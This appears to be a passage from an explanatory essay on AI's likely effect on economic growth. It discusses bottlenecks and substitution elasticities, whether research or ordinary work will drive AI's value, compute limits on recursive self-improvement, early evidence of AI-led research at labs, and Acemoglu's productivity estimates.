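In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that AI researchers expect so much more growth than economists do largely because the two groups disagree about weak links, these models' term for bottlenecks. Optimists have two main replies to the calculations above.

σ can change. It describes a fixed list of tasks, but people redesign their work when one task holds up the rest. A drug company with cheap, accurate simulations would run more of them and also look for animal tests to drop. The longer people have to reorganise, the less a given bottleneck should matter.

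Jones and Tonetti's model does allow for some redesign. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor steered by satellite. The model treats each new method as an improvement in the same task, so the historical data already include decades of redesign. The optimists' argument would change the forecast only if AI made redesign faster than it was in the past or removed steps altogether.

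The other reply, Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), accepts a low σ but disputes the timing. Once machines do every task that growth requires, a low σ no longer means that human labour limits growth. The post forecasts robots that can do general work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's data on automation end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that can transfer what they learn from one task to another. The post still forecasts weak links after 2030, but mostly in things like energy.

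In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones notes that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electrification, the car and the internet arrived. He and Tonetti list tasks that may need people for decades, including calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. A self-driving car won a desert race in 2005, but self-driving cars were still spreading slowly two decades later.

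The historical record is limited evidence about AI because none of those technologies could learn most kinds of work. They show how growth behaves when people still do many tasks, which both sides already accept. Jones himself thinks AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. His published essay allows for growth above 5% a year if AI eventually removes nearly all the weak links. Since finishing it, he has taken leave from Stanford University to work at Anthropic.

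Even rapid progress in AI may not lead to very fast economic growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, but think 4–5% growth is a more reasonable expectation than 10% over the next 10 to 15 years. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that disagreement among experts came more from their different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy than from their different views of how fast AI would improve.

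### Mathematics and the laboratory

Benjamin Jones predicted in 2025 that if bottlenecks limit AI, research should speed up most in fields where nearly every task is cognitive. He expected that superintelligent AI could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, but perhaps only modestly in drug development and particle physics.

Mathematics has since fitted the prediction well. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Moll and Imas cite it as evidence of the explosion in capabilities. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*, and a computer checked it. Finding and testing the idea both happened on computers, so no slow physical step held up the work. The 88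 hours may not include all the human work behind the proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

AI has made comparable leaps in parts of laboratory science. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, proposed about ten times as many stable materials as scientists previously knew. But someone still has to make each material and find a use for it. In *AI in Research & Development* (2026), a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Benjamin Jones says such discoveries are often only the beginning of a research process. Similarly, AlphaFold predicts protein shapes, which helps chemists look for a drug, but the drug then needs tests in cells, animals and people, and a trial must run long enough to show whether patients do better.

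There is little evidence on how much faster whole laboratories now work. The best-known study, a 2024 paper reporting large gains from AI in a materials laboratory, is no longer usable because the Massachusetts Institute of Technology disowned it in 2025 and said it had no confidence in the data. Hao and colleagues found that scientists who use AI publish three times as many papers as those who do not, but this may be partly because productive scientists take up AI sooner. Paper counts are also a poor measure of progress here, because AI speeds up writing and analysis whether or not experiments go any faster.

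National productivity figures cannot yet show how much AI has sped up research. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI's effect on American productivity appears small so far, and that most firms use it lightly or not at all. A drug that AI helped to design in 2025 would probably still be in trials, so even a large speed-up in research might not show in these figures for years.

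## Will most of AI's economic value come from research or from ordinary work?

The heads of the leading AI companies often describe scientific discovery as AI's greatest benefit. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind talks about curing all diseases and solving the problem of energy. Sam Altman of OpenAI expects AI to spread through the whole economy as the transistor did, but thinks its effect on science may be greater than its other effects. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also gives research a central place in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*.

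Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that an AI system able to do all research would be worth more in ordinary jobs than in research. Their 2025 essay, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, was published by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. They accept that using such a system only for research would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But they argue that formal research explains little of past growth, that AI can't improve itself for long without more computers, and that AI will take over many ordinary jobs before it can do everything a researcher does.

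### How much growth comes from research?

American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and total factor productivity (TFP) by about 0.8%. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes only 0.2 percentage points of this growth to research funded by private firms. Governments fund about a quarter of American research, but Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) attribute a quarter of TFP growth to public research, which adds another 0.2 points. Research therefore contributed about 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or roughly 20%. About half of labour productivity growth came from workers having more equipment. Erdil and Barnett attribute much of the rest to better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

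The 20% figure treats equipment as a separate source of growth. In most growth models, however, firms keep adding equipment per worker only because new ideas keep making it worthwhile. If ideas stopped improving, each additional machine would add less output, and the growth from equipment would fade. On this view, research's contribution should be measured against TFP growth alone, and it accounts for about half of that growth.

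Erdil and Barnett also compare the effects of labour and research on output. A 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, and they estimate that a 1% increase in research effort raises it by roughly a fifth as much, or 0.12%. Even if research caused all TFP growth, as Bloom and colleagues assume, 1% more research effort would eventually raise output by only about 0.3%.

But the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so a given number of AI workers would expand research by a far larger percentage than it would expand the workforce as a whole. The table compares the two uses, with equipment held fixed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that 1% more researchers raise research effort by 0.7%, and the table uses that figure.

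| AI workers added, relative to human workers | Output if all do ordinary work | Eventual output if all do research (0.3) | Eventual output if all do research (0.12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.06 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 900% | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Research is the better use of AI workers while they are scarce, even on Erdil and Barnett's estimate, but ordinary work is better once they are abundant because returns to research diminish faster. The research gains would also take decades to arrive in full. These calculations set σ at 1, so bottlenecks would reduce the largest numbers in the table.

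Firms may still prefer to use AI for ordinary work from the start. A company that develops a new idea captures only part of its value, because others copy it or build on it. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect most AI revenue to come from tasks outside research. Their argument is strong for revenue but weaker for total value, which also includes the benefits that spill over to other firms and to customers. These spillovers are hard to trace, which is the main reason to doubt the 0.2-point figure for private research. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge this objection but note that TFP differs between countries and periods for many reasons besides research.

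The historical shares are also a poor guide to the effects of a sudden, enormous increase in research, since research has never grown that way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects a burst of new technology to drive a rapid expansion of industry. In that case, most of the extra output would come from robots and factories, but research would have made them possible. Trammell and Korinek, however, find that automating production is the more reliable route to much faster growth, which supports Erdil and Barnett.

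GDP also largely omits the value of longer and healthier lives, one of the main things people want from research. It counts the sale of a cancer drug and the patient's later earnings, but not what the extra years are worth to the patient. Erdil and Barnett claim that ordinary work will be the more valuable use of AI socially as well as economically, but growth accounts can't establish that.

### Can AI improve itself without more computers?

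Research on AI itself might be an exception to these averages. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at AI research, and this workforce then builds still better systems. The loop could in principle run on a fixed number of chips, because more efficient software lets a company run more automated researchers on the same hardware.

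Erdil and Barnett think the loop would have about an even chance of making progress accelerate if software research needed only researchers. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, often by training models. The outcome depends on σ, which here describes how far researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, for example by choosing experiments more carefully.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out when the loop leads to explosive growth with computing held fixed. If σ is above 1, software progress explodes when φ + λ is above 1, which they consider possible. If σ is below 1, it explodes only when φ alone is above 1, the same condition that applies with human researchers and no AI. They think it fairly implausible that φ is that high.

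A low σ could still allow a period of acceleration before computing runs short. Progress speeds up as long as

s × λ / (1 − φ) > 1

where s is the percentage by which research effort rises when the number of researchers rises by 1%. Suppose researchers and computing each account for half of research costs at the start, so that s is 0.5. Once software is ten times as efficient, the company can run ten times as many AI researchers, but they share the same computing for experiments. At σ = 0.7, s falls to 0.27. Continued acceleration would then require λ / (1 − φ) to be above 3.7, compared with 2 at the start. If it were 3, progress would accelerate until software was about five times as efficient, and then slow down.

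This is how a σ of 0.7 could end the loop within a tenfold gain, as Erdil and Barnett predict. But they call their evidence low-quality because the 0.7 comes from a 2014 estimate for labour and capital in American factories. They also note that AI has had the fastest growth in computing for experiments and the fastest software progress of any software field studied, each roughly three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but it doesn't show how far better researchers could replace them.

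Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ directly from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and the companies bought more of it per employee. The size of that shift implies a σ of 2.58, which would make researchers and computing good substitutes.

But the models also grew, so a realistic experiment needed more computing power each year. Whitfill and Wu estimate a σ of about zero when they use the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of the largest models, instead of its raw computing power. At that value, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

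The data can't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had little information on research computing, so they assumed it was always one-third of the computing used to train models. A later estimate by Epoch AI, cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggests instead that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. A constant error in the ratio would not matter, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that a ratio that changed over time could badly distort the second estimate.

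Computing can also grow. Davidson and colleagues, whose model links several research sectors, simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough. The simulation does not show that automating software research alone would be enough, because the other sectors also speed up and higher output funds more research.

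Forethought, a research organisation, estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating progress: about 50% for software alone, about 65% for better chip designs and manufacturing methods, and about 80% for producing more chips. Producing more chips means building factories and power supplies, so the loop that Forethought considers most likely to work also needs a great deal of ordinary labour. This is close to Erdil and Barnett's view that AI relieves the shortage of computing only by spreading through the industries that supply it.

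*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates how close the software loop is to sustaining itself. It uses an index of AI capabilities on which Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7. If λ / (1 − φ) is about 1, as the paper assumes, progress would sustain its own acceleration when each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them four times as productive, after capabilities had risen by about 16 points since February 2025. That is 9% a point, below the 15% threshold, and the fourfold figure is very likely too high, according to the paper.

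Anthropic itself gives a lower figure for its research as a whole. In an August 2026 risk report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Even a doubling over 16 points would be a gain of just over 4% per point. But the effect of each point is probably rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

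Even a self-sustaining loop might do little for the rest of the economy at first. AI could become much better at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making software more efficient, while improving more slowly at messier work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

### Which jobs will AI take over first?

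Erdil and Barnett's last argument is that by the time AI can do all the tasks that research involves, it will already be able to do a large share of ordinary jobs. They took 14 tasks of medical scientists from an American database of occupations and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six, such as writing papers and grant applications. Only one of the five most important tasks was among the six. The others included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They also had GPT-4.5 classify the tasks of 12 research occupations, and many were classified as requiring physical work or complex use of a computer.

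Medical scientists are a poor guide to AI researchers, who do nearly all their work on computers. AI companies also have unusual reasons to automate their own research. Their researchers are expensive, so automating some of the work can save money even when the AI is expensive to run. The companies know the work well, face few rules about who must do it, and can often discard a failed experiment without losing much. AI can also speed up research long before it can do a researcher's entire job.

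Evidence from Anthropic supports this reply. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic began to publish figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI. Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a general instruction while people supervise. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), says that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it entirely on its own. The figures are based on about 15,000 tasks from Anthropic's internal records, and Claude itself rated the tasks, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

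Having Claude lead a task may also save less time than "lead" suggests, because people still choose what to work on and check the results. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. This may be one reason the company's research was not yet moving twice as fast.

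Ordinary firms have changed much less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Economists disagree about whether national statistics show any effect from AI. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo saw no sign of AI in data on jobs, productivity or inflation, while Erik Brynjolfsson argued that a productivity take-off had become visible.

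Other researchers are also well behind the AI companies in adopting AI. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists early that year and found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted agents that write and run code on their own.

So far, automation seems to depend more on the kind of work than on whether the job is research. It has gone further in AI research and mathematics than in many of the routine jobs that Erdil and Barnett expected AI to take over earlier, but this is not true of laboratory biology. Their prediction was about when AI will do research jobs completely, which has not happened even at Anthropic, so it could still prove right. But the early figures count against their broader claim that ordinary work will be the main channel at every stage, at least for progress in AI itself.

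Erdil still expects general automation to take longer than many people in the AI industry do. In a debate in November 2026, he put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while his opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, put it above 50%. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. For 2027, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

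In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 but rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. He has long argued that the models are less productive at work because they lack basic learning abilities.

### Could the gains from ordinary work be small?

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects little from either channel over the next decade. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimates the gain from ordinary work with a short formula:

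rise in TFP = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu starts from an estimate that AI could help with about 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value. A study of computer vision suggested that firms would find it profitable to automate about 23% of such tasks within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of the economy. Experiments with AI tools found that they cut labour costs by an average of about 27%. Labour is only part of a task's cost, so he reduces this to a total saving of about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. He lowers the estimate further because the experiments covered tasks that are relatively easy for AI to learn.

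The result depends almost entirely on the inputs. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) apply the same formula with their own reading of the evidence and get about 0.7 points a year. The formula multiplies its inputs, so estimates can differ tenfold without extreme assumptions. If AI affected 15% of the economy's tasks and cut their cost by 45%, TFP would rise by nearly 0.7 points a year. Aghion and Bunel get a similar result, 0.8 to 1.3 points, by assuming that AI will raise productivity as past technological revolutions did.

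Later estimates are also well above Acemoglu's. *AI Economics* (2026) explains that Anthropic combined the same framework with data on how people use Claude and obtained 0.7 to 1.8 points a year. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) projected the gains separately for 65 American industries and found that AI could add up to 0.9 points a year. Acemoglu's inputs come from studies of much weaker systems, so his figure for the share of tasks that AI can profitably do looks too low today. But the executives' survey supports his view that firms can take years to turn a capable tool into higher output.

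Acemoglu also leaves out scientific advances made by AI, which he did not expect to have large effects within ten years. His formula could not capture them because it adds up savings on existing tasks, which are a level effect. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare this kind of gain to the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until most buildings had electric lighting. They contrast the light bulb with the microscope, which had a longer-lasting effect because it made further discoveries possible. AI could therefore produce a small gain from ordinary work over ten years and a much larger gain from research later.
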